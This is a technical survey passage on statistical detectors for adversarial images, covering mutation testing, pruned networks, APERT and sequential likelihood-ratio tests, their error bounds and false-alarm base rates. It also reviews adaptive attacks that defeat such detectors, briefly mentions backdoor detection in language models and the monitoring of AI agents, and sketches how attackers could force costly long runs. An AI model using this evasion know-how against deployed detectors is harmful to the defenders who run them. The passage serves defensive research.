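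The pruned networks still classified images well. On CIFAR-10, the original network was 93.0% accurate, and every pruned network was at least 85.3% accurate. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the original was 95.6% accurate and the pruned networks at least 91.4%. Networks based on graphs with shorter paths between nodes were more accurate and, in most cases, slightly better at separating attacked images from clean ones.

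Besides saving computation, pruning produces networks that learn their own decision boundaries during retraining. Mutants have boundaries very similar to the original network's, because they differ from it in only a few places. Chen and colleagues therefore expected pruned networks to have an advantage against high-confidence attacks, since an attacked image that is well inside the wrong region for the original network may still be on the right side for many of the pruned ones.

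They tested both methods on six attacks and on natural mistakes, with a cap of 100 networks per image:

| | CIFAR-10: pruned networks | CIFAR-10: mutants | SVHN: pruned networks | SVHN: mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labelled images detected | 93.61% | 74.74% | 94.46% | 44.79% |
| Average networks used | 30.04 | 51.12 | 28.50 | 77.16 |
| Computation, in runs of the original network | 1.6 | 51 | 1.5 | 77 |

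The last row is calculated from Chen and colleagues' figure of 5.22% for a pruned network's computation relative to a mutant's. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught more attacks than the mutant-based detector with about a thirtieth of the computation. The cap of 100 pruned networks also limits the computation for clean images, because running all 100 takes only about as much as five runs of the original network.

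However, the cap of 100 puts the mutants at a disadvantage. With an indifference region of 10% on each side of the threshold, an alarm requires at least 15 label changes at any threshold. At the CIFAR-10 threshold from the original mutation-testing experiments, an image needs about 20 changes to raise an alarm by its hundredth mutant. The cap therefore raises the lowest detectable change rate from about 6% to about 20%. Wang and colleagues had a pool of 500 mutants. Chen and colleagues reasonably considered that too many for practical use, but some of the gap comes from the cap.

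The reported AUROC figures support this reading. For mutants made with neuron activation inverse, the AUROC on SVHN was between 0.88 and 0.97, which is good separation, yet the method caught fewer than half of the images. The change rates contained much more information than the capped test used. The pruned networks were still better on most attacks, at 0.98 to 0.997 on SVHN, so their advantage doesn't come only from the cap. They were weaker on natural mistakes, with an AUROC of about 0.91.

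Chen and colleagues' text also gives no false-alarm rate on clean images to go with the detection rates of 93.61% and 94.46%. This matters because a detector can always catch more attacks by flagging more images. The high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the chosen one produced. They say that they set the threshold using clean images, but they also describe comparing possible thresholds on clean and attacked images together. If they chose it that way, they tuned the detector partly on the attacks it was meant to detect.

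The test may rarely declare an image clean under this cap. If the threshold is below about 13%, even 100 unchanged labels aren't enough to clear an image, so the program needs a rule for undecided runs. The obvious rule is to pass every image that hasn't been flagged after 100 votes. This gives a one-sided detector, which stops early only for suspicious images and uses all 100 votes on the others. That may be acceptable if the networks take little compute to run.

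Preparing the pruned networks probably takes the most time, because each one needs retraining, whereas a mutant needs only an accuracy check. Chen and colleagues argue that detection time matters more than training time. This is true for a network that stays in service for months, but less so for one that its owner updates weekly, since each update needs a new pool.

### Later uses of mutation testing

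Researchers have since used mutants to detect backdoored inputs too. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a network's training so that it gives a chosen label to any input containing a trigger, such as a small square or a particular word. The code repository *backdoor samples detection* runs an SPRT detector on both adversarial and backdoored MNIST images, with a separate set of mutants for each. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) extended mutation testing to backdoored inputs of language models.

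Later work also still uses the label change rate as a standard of comparison. *NCCR* (2025) uses mutation testing as its first baseline, and the reference list of *Learning to Verify* (2026) includes graph-guided testing, by then published in the journal *Computers & Security*. *NCCR*'s own detector instead calculates a set of measurements for an image and uses a trained classifier to label the image as adversarial or not.

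*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) is closer to the older approach in that it makes several altered versions of an image and uses clean images to set its threshold. It runs these versions through both the deployed network and a second network designed to weaken adversarial changes. It then compares the two networks' internal features, which can reveal a disturbance even when no label changes.

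## Using scores in place of votes

Counting votes discards the probabilities that the network computes on every run. Suppose the network gives an image's top label a probability of 0.99, and gives the same label 0.98 and 0.52 on two altered copies. A detector that counts label changes treats the two copies alike, though the label nearly changed on the second.

We can estimate how many more runs a test needs when it uses labels instead of scores. Suppose each run gives a normally distributed score whose mean is slightly higher for attacked images than for clean ones, and the label changes whenever the score passes a fixed level. By Wald's equation, the number of runs is inversely proportional to the average evidence per run. A test based on labels then needs about 1.6 times as many runs as one based on scores if the label changes in half of the runs, and 7.6 times as many if it changes in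 only 2.3% of them. Detectors often work with change rates this low, so using scores could greatly reduce the number of runs they need.

### Score changes that leave the label alone

Roth and colleagues' detector relies on such hidden changes. It adds noise to the image and measures how the gap in raw scores, before softmax, changes between the top label and each other label. The noise has no consistent effect on a clean image's gaps, but it partly undoes an attack, so the original label of an attacked image tends to gain on the top one.

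Some pairs of labels are easier to confuse than others, so Roth and colleagues standardise each change using the mean and spread for that pair on clean images. They average the result over many noise draws and flag the image if any label's average exceeds the threshold for its pair. They choose the thresholds on separate clean and attacked images, aiming for a false-alarm rate below 1%.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 93.8% and 99.1% of PGD images, depending on the network, with false alarms on 0.2% to 1.4% of clean ones. On five ImageNet networks, it caught at least 99.6%, with false alarms on at most 1.9%. A majority vote would probably have failed on most of these images, because noise raised the probability of the original label but didn't make it the highest. The PGD images were also slightly further from the nearest decision boundary than clean images were, which would hurt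 any detector that looks for images close to a boundary.

The detector needs a large, fixed number of runs. Roth and colleagues drew 256 noisy copies of each image for each type and strength of noise, and the time per image grows in proportion to the number of copies. They report that using fewer copies and a single well-chosen type of noise made the detector about ten times faster without a large loss in performance.

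The detection rate fell to 71% to 81%, with false alarms on 3% to 5% of clean images, when the attacker knew about the detector and optimised the attack over 100 noisy copies.

### What a sequential test on scores would need

To stop early when using scores, a defender would ideally run an SPRT on them. Each hypothesis is then a probability distribution of scores instead of a single vote share. The defender can estimate the distribution for clean images from examples, but the distribution for attacked images differs from attack to attack. Wang and colleagues set nMutant's threshold from clean images alone because of the same difficulty.

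Scores from altered copies of one image all depend on that image, so a clean but fragile image will give suspicious scores every time. A test that multiplies the copies' separate likelihood ratios will count the same fragility repeatedly. The correct ratio uses the joint distribution of the sequence of scores, which is much harder to estimate. Vote-based tests avoid this problem because their hypotheses concern the vote share of the one image being tested.

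When the distributions are unknown, researchers have either kept Wald's two thresholds and tuned them on data or trained a model to estimate the likelihood ratio.

### APERT: two thresholds learned from examples

Yadav, Mundra and colleagues (2020) took the tuning approach in *Efficient detection of adversarial images*. They started with a simple detector called PERT, which uses principal component analysis to rewrite each image as a sum of components, ordered from those along which the collection of images varies most to those along which it varies least. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 components, and the last thousand or so barely affect how an image looks. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial changes lie mainly in these minor components.

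PERT adds random noise to the minor components, converts the result back into an image and runs the network on it. It repeats this up to 25 times and raises an alarm at the first label change. A clean image whose label never changes therefore takes all 25 runs.

The adaptive version, APERT, also uses the network's probabilities. After each alteration, it measures the distance between the probabilities for the original image and those for the altered copy, and divides by the number of labels to get a number *q*. It then updates the product

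$$R_k=\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{q_j}{|1-q_j|}.$$

If the product rises above an upper threshold, APERT reports an attack. If it falls below a lower threshold, or if the alterations run out, APERT passes the image as clean. In the main version, APERT also reports an attack as soon as the label changes, whatever the product is.

Yadav and colleagues look for thresholds that minimise the average number of alterations while keeping false alarms and missed detections within chosen limits. Training works on one image at a time, with equal numbers of clean and attacked images:

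1. Nudge each threshold up or down at random and run the test on the image. Then nudge both the opposite way and run it again.
2. Give each run a cost: the number of alterations, plus a penalty if the answer was wrong.
3. Move the thresholds towards the cheaper pair.
4. Adjust the penalties, more slowly. With a 5% limit on false alarms, each false alarm raises its penalty by 0.95 of a step and each correctly passed clean image lowers it by 0.05, so the penalty settles only when the rate is 5%. The penalty for missed detections works the same way.

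The thresholds and penalties converged in the experiments, but Yadav and colleagues could not prove that they always would. Training also leaves out the label-change rule that the finished detector uses. Because this rule adds some false alarms, Yadav and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit in training to compensate.

APERT's product resembles a likelihood ratio, but *q* is a distance between two outputs, not a probability. If *q* were the probability that the image is attacked, judged from one altered copy and with attacks as common as clean images, then *q*/(1−*q*) would be the likelihood ratio for that copy. A true likelihood ratio has no tendency to rise on clean images, and Wald's bound on false alarms depends on that. APERT's product isn't guaranteed to have this property, so its error rates have to be measured.

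The printed definition of *q* also can't be exactly what the program used. Two lists of probabilities can differ by at most √2 in Euclidean distance, so with ten labels *q* is at most 0.141 and each factor at most 0.165. The product would then shrink with each alteration, so it could cross the upper threshold only at the first. Yet without the label-change rule, APERT took 1.21 alterations on average to catch a PGD image, so some alarms came after the first. Perhaps the program used raw scores, which can differ by much more. That would also explain the absolute value in the denominator, which is unnecessary if *q* is always below 1.

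### Where APERT saves time

APERT needed far fewer alterations than PERT on a test set that was half clean and half attacked. The L-BFGS attack in the table is the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013.

| Attack | Alterations: PERT | Alterations: APERT | Detected: PERT | Detected: APERT | Detected: APERT, product only | Seconds: PERT | Seconds: APERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
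| Carlini-Wagner | 13.3 | 1.85 | 97.1% | 98.1% | 84.1% | 4.13 | 0.61 |
| L-BFGS | 13.5 | 2.19 | 96.3% | 94.4% | 80.6% | 4.79 | 0.70 |
| FGSM | 15.5 | 2.14 | 79.3% | 87.6% | 65.3% | 4.64 | 0.64 |
| PGD | 14.48 | 2.20 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 65.5% | 4.42 | 0.65 |

Yadav and colleagues tuned the detectors to have similar false-alarm rates, between 4% and 6.5%. APERT's rate was about half a percentage point higher than PERT's in each comparison, which gives APERT a slight advantage.

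Almost all of the reduction in alterations from PERT to APERT is on clean images, where the average fell from 25 to 2.37. On Carlini-Wagner images it fell only from 1.19 to 1.02. If most traffic were clean, APERT would therefore need about ten times fewer alterations than PERT, compared with seven times fewer on the test set, where half the images were attacked. The mutation-based detectors, by contrast, are slowest on clean images.

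Multiplying small values of *q* makes the product fall quickly. The lower threshold for the product was 10⁻¹⁰ at the start of training. If the threshold stayed close to that value, an image with a *q* of 0.0004 for every alteration would pass after three alterations.

Much of APERT's detection, however, comes from the label-change rule. Without it, APERT caught 84.1% of Carlini-Wagner images instead of 98.1%, and 65.5% of PGD images instead of 84.5%. So in practice APERT detects many attacks from a single changed vote and uses the scores mainly to decide when a clean image has had enough runs.

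A lower cap would have given PERT some of the same saving. In a separate experiment with a cap of 5, PERT caught 96.5% of Carlini-Wagner images and falsely flagged 1.2% of clean ones. The cap matters more for PGD, where lowering it from 25 to 5 reduced detection from 75% to 55%. Comparing APERT with PERT at several caps would have shown how much the learned thresholds add.

The number of components altered also has a large effect. When Yadav and colleagues raised the number from 500 to 1,500 with a cap of 10, APERT's detection of PGD rose from 64% to 88%, and false alarms rose from 2.4% to 7.1%.

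### Estimating the likelihood ratio

The main work on estimating the likelihood ratio itself aims at fast classification, not at defence against adversarial examples. The observations are successive measurements of an object or frames of a video, and the task is to decide which class they belong to.

An early example is *WaldBoost* (Šochman and Matas, 2005), a method for quickly deciding whether each region of a photograph contains a face. It uses AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that adds up the outputs of many simple classifiers. As the number of classifiers grows, the sum approaches a quantity that depends only on the likelihood ratio, so WaldBoost can put thresholds on the sum without estimating the joint distribution. At each step, it searches the training examples for a cut-off at which the share of background regions rejected is at least *A* times the share of faces rejected. This is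 the inequality behind Wald's upper threshold, with proportions of training examples in place of probabilities. The method is still an approximation, because the sum may not be close to its limit after only a few classifiers.

Most regions of a photograph contain no face, and missing a face is worse than a false detection. Šochman and Matas therefore let the test reject a region early but never accept one early, so only the rare regions that look like faces take every measurement. They report figures of 3.32 for their detector, WaldBoost, and 25.16 for an earlier type of face detector, apparently the average number of measurements per region. A defender with mostly clean traffic could likewise pass clean images early and give suspicious ones the full number of runs.

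Video frames are harder to handle because neighbouring frames are similar and so don't provide independent evidence. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues point out in *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy* (2020) that Wald's error bounds don't require independence, as long as the ratio is correct for the whole sequence. Their method, SPRT-TANDEM, trains a neural network to estimate the probability of each class from a short run of frames, then uses Bayes' rule to convert these probabilities into a likelihood ratio.

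Suppose the two classes are equally common and each frame depends only on the one before. Write *g* for the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to the first class. After three frames, the log ratio is

$$\ln\Lambda_3=g(x_1,x_2)+g(x_2,x_3)-g(x_2).$$

The middle frame appears in both pairs, so the last term subtracts its evidence once to avoid counting it twice. A setting called the order determines how many earlier frames each frame may depend on. At order zero, the formula adds the log odds of the individual frames, which is what APERT's product would do if *q* were a genuine probability of attack.

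Ebihara and colleagues tested SPRT-TANDEM on three video tasks. The first was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even as the noise hiding it cleared over 20 frames. With an average of five frames, SPRT-TANDEM at order ten was 99.4% accurate, compared with 97.9% for the best rival that could also stop early and 93.8% for a network that always used five frames. Telling handstand push-ups from handstand walking was harder. SPRT-TANDEM reached 96.2% with an average of ten frames, and the best early-stopping rival tested reached 94.3%. On videos of real and fake faces, SPRT-TANDEM was 99.8% accurate after an average of 1.19 frames.

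Allowing for dependence helped only modestly. On the digits, order ten was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than order zero with an average of two frames, and the difference had vanished by ten frames. Ebihara and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and measured the accuracy at each, so these results give little evidence about whether Wald's formulas would have produced the error rates a user asked for.

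Later work improved the estimates. *The Power of Log-Sum-Exp* (2021) introduced a training objective under which the estimated ratios approach the true ones as the training set grows. Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* that the networks could still estimate the ratio badly because of a problem they call overnormalization, which keeps the test from reaching its optimum. They designed two new versions of the networks to avoid it.

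### Learning thresholds for a deadline

The test also needs a deadline, because videos end and people walk out of a camera's view. SPRT-TANDEM chose the more likely class when the frames ran out. *Learning the Optimal Stopping for Early Classification within Finite Horizons* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, FIRMBOUND, which accounts for the deadline from the start.

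FIRMBOUND computes its stopping thresholds backwards from the deadline, when the test must stop. The risk of stopping at any frame is the probability of a wrong answer times the penalty for one. One frame before the deadline, the test should stop if the risk of stopping then is no greater than the penalty for using another frame plus the average risk after seeing it. Repeating the comparison back to the first frame gives thresholds that usually narrow towards the deadline. The average future risk has no formula, so FIRMBOUND estimates it from training sequences. The version with a proof of convergence took about 10 hours to train on a simple artificial dataset, and a faster approximation took about 20 minutes.

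Ebihara and colleagues acknowledge that FIRMBOUND didn't always achieve a better trade-off between speed and accuracy than fixed thresholds. Its stopping times did vary less at the same average length. On the face videos, for instance, their variance fell from 2.87 to 1.97.

*CC-AOS* trains one model to handle many combinations of deadline and cost per observation, whereas FIRMBOUND needs a new fit for each. On recordings of engine noise, the single model had a combined cost of errors and observations about 16% lower than separately fitted models of FIRMBOUND's type. On average, though, it only matched well-tuned fixed thresholds, so tuning two fixed thresholds on data seems a sensible starting point for a defender.

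### Error limits for a learned ratio

An estimated ratio can be wrong, and Wald's thresholds then no longer give the intended error rates. In the "cat" and "dog" test with hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, if a model overstated the log ratio by a factor of two, the test would stop at a lead of 4 instead of 8, and its error rate would rise from 3.8% to 16.5%.

It is possible to get a firm limit on false alarms even from a bad estimate. Forré and Brenner (2026), in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing*, do this for particle physics, where researchers can simulate data under each hypothesis but can't calculate its probability. For each new observation *z*, they draw *K* fresh samples under H₀ and calculate

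$$E=\frac{(K+1)\,h(z)}{h(z)+h(z_1)+\dots+h(z_K)},$$

where *h* is any positive score, usually learned. If H₀ is true, *z* is just one of *K*+1 interchangeable samples, so *E* averages exactly 1 whatever *h* is. Ville's inequality then applies to the product of these factors, just as it does to a true likelihood ratio, and a threshold of 1/α keeps false alarms within α. A poor score makes the test slow to detect anything, but it can't cause extra false alarms.

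This method needs independent observations. It could test whether someone has begun attacking a stream of unrelated images, with clean images as the reference samples. It would not work on repeated alterations of one image, because a fragile clean image would stand out from the reference images every time.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, avoid this problem by treating each whole sequence as one observation. They use the test to monitor AI agents. A separate model scores each step an agent takes, and the test raises an alarm if the task seems to be going wrong. They estimate the likelihood ratio from some of their labelled examples. They then take other examples in which the agent succeeded, record the highest value the ratio reached in each, and set the alarm threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it.

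A defender could do the same with clean images, and would need at least 59 of them to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The proof holds for any running score, so it would also cover APERT's product if the calibration included the label-change rule. The limit applies to new images drawn from the same source as the calibration images. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the two hypotheses to limit missed detections instead. The defender would then have to calibrate on attacked images, and the limit would hold only for the mix of attacks in those images.

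## What the error bounds cover and what an attacker can change

Calibrating a detector on clean images limits how many clean images it flags. The error bounds of an SPRT cover only some of a detector's mistakes, although they seem to offer the same kind of guarantee.

### What a 5% limit guarantees

On MNIST, model mutation testing compares a label change rate of 3.97% with one of 4.85%, with both error limits set at 5%. The test has at most about a 5% chance of flagging an image whose true change rate is 3.97% or less, and at most about a 5% chance of clearing one whose rate is 4.85% or more. Overshoot can raise either probability to 5.26%.

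The error bounds hold only if the votes are independent and all have the same chance of a label change, the image's change rate is outside the indifference region, and no cap ends the run early. Even then, they cover only the mistake of putting the change rate on the wrong side of the threshold because of an unlucky draw of alterations.

The test's error bounds would cover mistakes in telling clean images from attacked ones only if every clean image had a change rate below the indifference region and every attacked image had one above it. Descriptions of these detectors often overstate what the bounds cover. Wang and colleagues write that nMutant's limits give "a 95% confidence when a decision is made", and Chen and colleagues define α as the probability that the detector misclassifies a normal image as adversarial.

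The limits don't guarantee that a label is correct either. SATYA's limits were one in a million, yet it gave the wrong label to 28% of clean images on CaffeNet. In most of those cases the network had already mislabelled the image, and the votes around the boundary produced the same label.

### Sampling error and overlap

A detector can flag a clean image for two reasons. The image may have a low change rate but happen to produce an unusual run of label changes, which is sampling error. Or it may have a high change rate, like an attacked image. In the second case, the change rates of clean and attacked images overlap, and more votes only make the detector more likely to flag the image.

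Overlap can explain why model mutation testing flagged 10.3% of clean MNIST images with both error limits set to 5%. Suppose 89.7% of clean images have a change rate of 1% and the other 10.3% have a rate of 29%. The average rate is then 3.88%, which matches the measured average. The test almost never flags the first group and almost always flags the second, so it flags 10.3% of clean images with hardly any sampling error. Tightening both limits to one in a million would make the test nearly five times as long but would not change the false-alarm rate. The true mix of rates is surely less simple, but some group of clean images with high change rates must exist. That group must be larger on CIFAR-10, where the detector flagged 26% of clean images.

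Missed attacks have the same two causes. nMutant also set both limits at 5%, but averaged over its four attacks and four sensitivity settings, it missed about 18% of attacked images on MNIST and 32% on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence, because nMutant's published counts don't fit its own formula.

The AUROC figures give firmer evidence of overlap. Suppose a detector knew every image's change rate exactly and used a threshold that wrongly flags a fraction *a* of clean images and misses a fraction *b* of attacked ones. Pick one clean and one attacked image at random. With probability (1−*a*)(1−*b*), the clean image is below the threshold and the attacked one is above it, so the attacked image has the higher rate. The AUROC is the total probability that the attacked image has the higher rate, so

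$$(1-a)(1-b)\;\le\;\text{AUROC}.$$

Keeping both errors at 5% therefore requires an AUROC of at least 0.95², or 0.9025. Several of the figures that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 are lower than that:

| Votes from | Attack | AUROC | Larger error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants, neuron activation inverse | FGSM | 0.896 | 5.4% |
| Mutants, neuron activation inverse | Black-box | 0.874 | 6.5% |
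| Altered images | JSMA | 0.875 | 6.4% |
| Altered images | Carlini-Wagner | 0.839 | 8.4% |
| Mutants, neuron switching | FGSM | 0.756 | 13.1% |
| Mutants, neuron switching | Black-box | 0.707 | 15.9% |

No threshold could keep both errors within 5% for these attacks, even if the detector ran every mutant or a thousand altered copies. The last column is also very optimistic. If the change rates of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.874 would mean that both errors are about 21% at the threshold that makes them equal.

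Changing the size of the alterations doesn't reliably remove the overlap. Large alterations change the labels of clean images too, while very small ones change almost nothing. When Wang and colleagues applied neuron switching to 0.5% of the neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, black-box images changed label 0.08% of the time. With a pool of 500 mutants, that averages less than one change per image, so most of these images must have kept their label under every mutant, just as stable clean images do. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in a small digit-recognition network. Lightly altered mutants made with neuron activation inverse gave the same outputs as the original on every attacked input, and mutants made by weight shuffling did so even when heavily altered.

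A defender who mainly wants a firm limit on false alarms can calibrate the whole test on clean images, as with scores, but every increase in the threshold lets more attacked images through.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that flags only 5% of clean images can produce alarms that are nearly all false. If a fraction π of inputs are attacks, and the detector catches a fraction *d* of attacks and flags a fraction *f* of clean inputs, then

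$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

On MNIST, model mutation testing detects 96.4% of attacks and falsely flags 10.3% of normal inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, only 0.9% of its alarms are real.

Even if the detector made each kind of error on exactly 5% of images, only 1.9% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, either attacks would have to make up nearly 10% of the traffic, or the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%. Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of clean inputs. A 1% false-alarm rate is stricter than most settings in the work on voting, but if one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would still produce about ten false alarms for every real one.

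Rerunning the test on the flagged images would help only with sampling error, because a clean image that half the mutants relabel will raise an alarm every time.

The proportion improves if the defender also wants to catch natural mistakes, as Wang and colleagues do. Their MNIST network mislabels 1.7% of test images without any attack. If the detector catches these as often as it catches attacks, about 15% of its alarms point to a wrong label. That might justify having a person check the alarms in medical imaging, but probably not on a website that receives millions of photographs.

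### Votes from a reused pool

Independent votes are easy to get when the defender alters the image. SATYA and nMutant draw fresh random changes for every vote, so one vote gives no information about the next once the image's change rate is known. Mutants share nearly all their weights, but their votes on a given image are still independent draws if the defender makes each mutant separately by the same random procedure.

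To save time, however, a defender would normally reuse one pool of mutants for every image. Each image still has at most about a 5% chance of a sampling error, averaged over all the pools the defender might have made, but the errors on different images are no longer independent.

If 10,000 clean images each have a 5% chance of a sampling error, a detector that uses fresh votes wrongly flags about 500 of them, and rarely fewer than 450 or more than 550. With a shared pool, an unlucky set of mutants can affect many images at once. In the extreme case, where every image responds to each mutant in the same way, one pool in twenty would flag all 10,000 images and the others would flag none. The average error rate across pools would still be 5%, but no single pool would have that rate.

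The size of the pool also limits how precisely the defender can estimate a change rate. If an image's true rate, over all the mutants the defender could have made, is 3.97%, an average of about 20 out of 500 mutants will relabel it. The threshold of 4.41% corresponds to 22 mutants, but in about one pool in four, 23 or more will relabel the image. In those pools, even a detector that ran every mutant would put the image on the wrong side of the threshold. The pool would have to be many times larger to justify an indifference region this narrow.

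The defender can avoid much of this by treating the pool as a fixed part of the detector. The defender would set the threshold on clean images using that pool, then measure the false-alarm rate on other clean images before deployment. Shuffling the mutants for each image also helps, because otherwise the same first few dozen determine the result of every short run.

### Attacked images with stable labels

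The probabilities so far come from random draws, but an attacker chooses the image. The simplest way to evade a detector that counts label changes is to use an attacked image whose label rarely changes under mutation. If every mutant keeps the original label, the MNIST test classifies the image as clean after 320 mutants. The test's conclusion about the change rate is correct, so the error limits still hold.

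Attacked images far from the decision boundary are likely to behave like this. Chen and colleagues checked by selecting 500 attacked images that the network had mislabelled with a confidence above 0.9, and compared the detection rates with those for all attacked images:

| | CIFAR-10: all | CIFAR-10: high confidence | SVHN: all | SVHN: high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 74.7% | 58.7% | 44.8% | 32.6% |
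| Pruned networks | 93.6% | 94.3% | 94.5% | 91.7% |

The mutants lost 12 to 16 percentage points, while the pruned networks barely changed. With a cap of 20 networks per image, the mutants caught almost none of the high-confidence images and the pruned networks caught about 61%. An alarm requires at least 15 label changes at these settings, so for each image the pruned networks caught, at least three quarters of those that ran must have given a different label from the original. This supports the idea that separately retrained networks have usefully different boundaries. But the images came from ordinary attacks that were not designed to fool the pruned networks, so this was a fairly mild test.

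In theory, an attacker can make attacked data indistinguishable from clean data. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, studied an attacker who sees the data before changing it. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and 100 tosses give 60 heads and 40 tails. The attacker can change all the tails to heads and 40 randomly chosen heads to tails. The record still has 60 heads in random order, although 80 of its 100 entries are false. If the attacker has to change more than 80% of the entries, too few heads remain, and Smirnov proves that a defender can reliably detect the attack with enough tosses.

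Smirnov also considers *n* normally distributed numbers, each of which the attacker must move up or down by an amount *a*. If *a* is below about 2.2/√(ln *n*), the attacker can choose the directions so that the altered numbers look like a fresh, untouched sample. The false-alarm and miss rates of any test then add up to nearly 1, which is barely better than guessing. An attacker who must choose the directions before seeing the numbers is much easier to catch, because the changes become detectable once *a* reaches roughly *n*^(−1/4). If *n* is the number of colour values in a CaffeNet input, the two limits are about 0.64 and 0.05 standard deviations.

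This shows that overlap depends partly on the attacker, but it doesn't prove that anyone can hide an attack on a real classifier so completely, because images aren't lists of independent normal numbers. A vote share is a property of the image, so if attacked images had the same distribution as clean ones, their vote shares would too, and no number of votes could separate them.

### Attacks designed for the detector

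In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to get past it. Voting detectors have no secret that would obviously prevent this, because anyone with the network can alter images at random and estimate their change rates.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes attacks that defeated all ten detectors tested. The detector closest to voting runs the network 30 times, switching off a random set of neurons each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It caught 75% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack adapted to it, but a better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. Testing only the first adaptive attack would have made the detector seem much stronger than it was.

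Randomness made the attacker's job harder. On CIFAR-10, the successful attack changed images about five times as much as an attack on the undefended network, though people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner called the randomised detector the only one of the ten that was not completely broken, and thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work. Keeping the network's weights secret added little protection. On MNIST, 90% of attacks prepared on a separately trained network also worked on the hidden one, and making the changes about 15% larger raised the share to 98%.

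Later defenders usually tested their methods against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had been tested against adaptive attacks. Roth and colleagues' score-based detector was among them. Another defence combined two checks that seem hard to pass together: the network's output must be stable under random noise, and the image must not be too far from the decision boundary. The second check would have stopped the high-confidence images that defeat tests using noise alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found adversarial images that passed both.

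Tramèr and colleagues also tested ME-Net, which randomly hides parts of an image and reconstructs it before classification. The original attack left a standard ME-Net model with 35% accuracy. An attack that accounted for the random masks reduced this to 15%. They say that some versions of the underlying ideas may well improve robustness.

Neither study tested SATYA, nMutant or model mutation testing. I expect they would do badly, since they rely on the same instability under random changes. Chen and colleagues argue that detectors made of many networks should be harder to target than detectors that use one. Their pruned networks do look harder to target than mutants, but they didn't test the argument with an adaptive attack. The detector that Carlini and Wagner defeated also used many random versions of a network, although these were much more alike.

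### Recent evaluations

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is slightly more favourable to defenders. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns an attacker places in part of a scene. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, but defences with complex or random components resisted them relatively well. One defence used a diffusion model, which generates images through a series of random steps, and this randomness made it harder to optimise an attack against the defence.

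*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) instead looks for suspicious patterns in the sequence of queries sent to a classifier. An adaptive attack still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding a substantial amount of noise. The paper argues that so much noise defeats the purpose of the attack, which is more reasonable when a person will look at the image than when only a machine will. Watching queries also can't catch an attacker who prepares the image on another network and sends it once.

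*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) attacked each of its detectors directly. Four standard detectors, which use the network's confidence or internal activity, let through between 97% and 100% of the successful attacks. The paper's own detector is a second network, called a verifier, which raises an alarm when it gives too little probability to the label the first network chose. Its designers trained it on attacks aimed at both networks. The results were much better, but still not good:

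| Images | Clean images flagged | Attacks let through, small change to every pixel | Attacks let through, limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51% | 38% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks. Without that training, the verifier let through 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10. The training used only the first kind of attack in the table, which probably explains the poor results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the attacker could distribute the change differently. The verifier needs just one extra run per image, so a voting detector that uses dozens of runs needs evidence that it does better under the same conditions.

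The problem extends beyond small image classifiers. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that current commercial AI models that read images are still vulnerable, and they describe the problem as largely unsolved.

### Forcing long runs

Stopping early also gives an attacker a new target, the defender's computing time. An SPRT takes longest when the votes are evenly split between its hypotheses. An attacker who only wants to slow the system down therefore needs images with split votes, whether or not the network labels them correctly. Some naturally ambiguous photographs might split the votes enough.

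The caps limit how much extra computation an attacker can cause. With SATYA's settings, an image with a vote share of 0.9 takes about 144 votes, while one with evenly split votes nearly always reaches the cap of 2,000, about fourteen times as many. If one image in thirteen had evenly split votes and the rest had a share of 0.9, the votes would take about twice as much computation as they would without the split images. APERT has a similar weakness, since it clears a typical clean image after 2.37 alterations but may use up to 25.

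An attacker can add more work to a detector that saves more computation on ordinary images. Model mutation testing is less exposed because it is already slow on clean images. A completely stable image takes 320 mutants and the pool contains only 500, so an attacker can increase the work by little more than half. Graph-guided testing is even better protected, because running its maximum of 100 pruned networks takes about as much computation as five runs of the original network.

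A low cap is the obvious protection, but the defender then has to decide what to do with undecided images. If the detector passes them, an attacker only needs an image that stays undecided until the cap, rather than one with a very stable label. If it flags them, anyone with enough ambiguous images can fill the review queue. A defender who can identify senders could instead limit the total votes used on each sender's images, so that a flood of difficult images mostly delays the person who sent them.

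## Certifying a label with randomised smoothing

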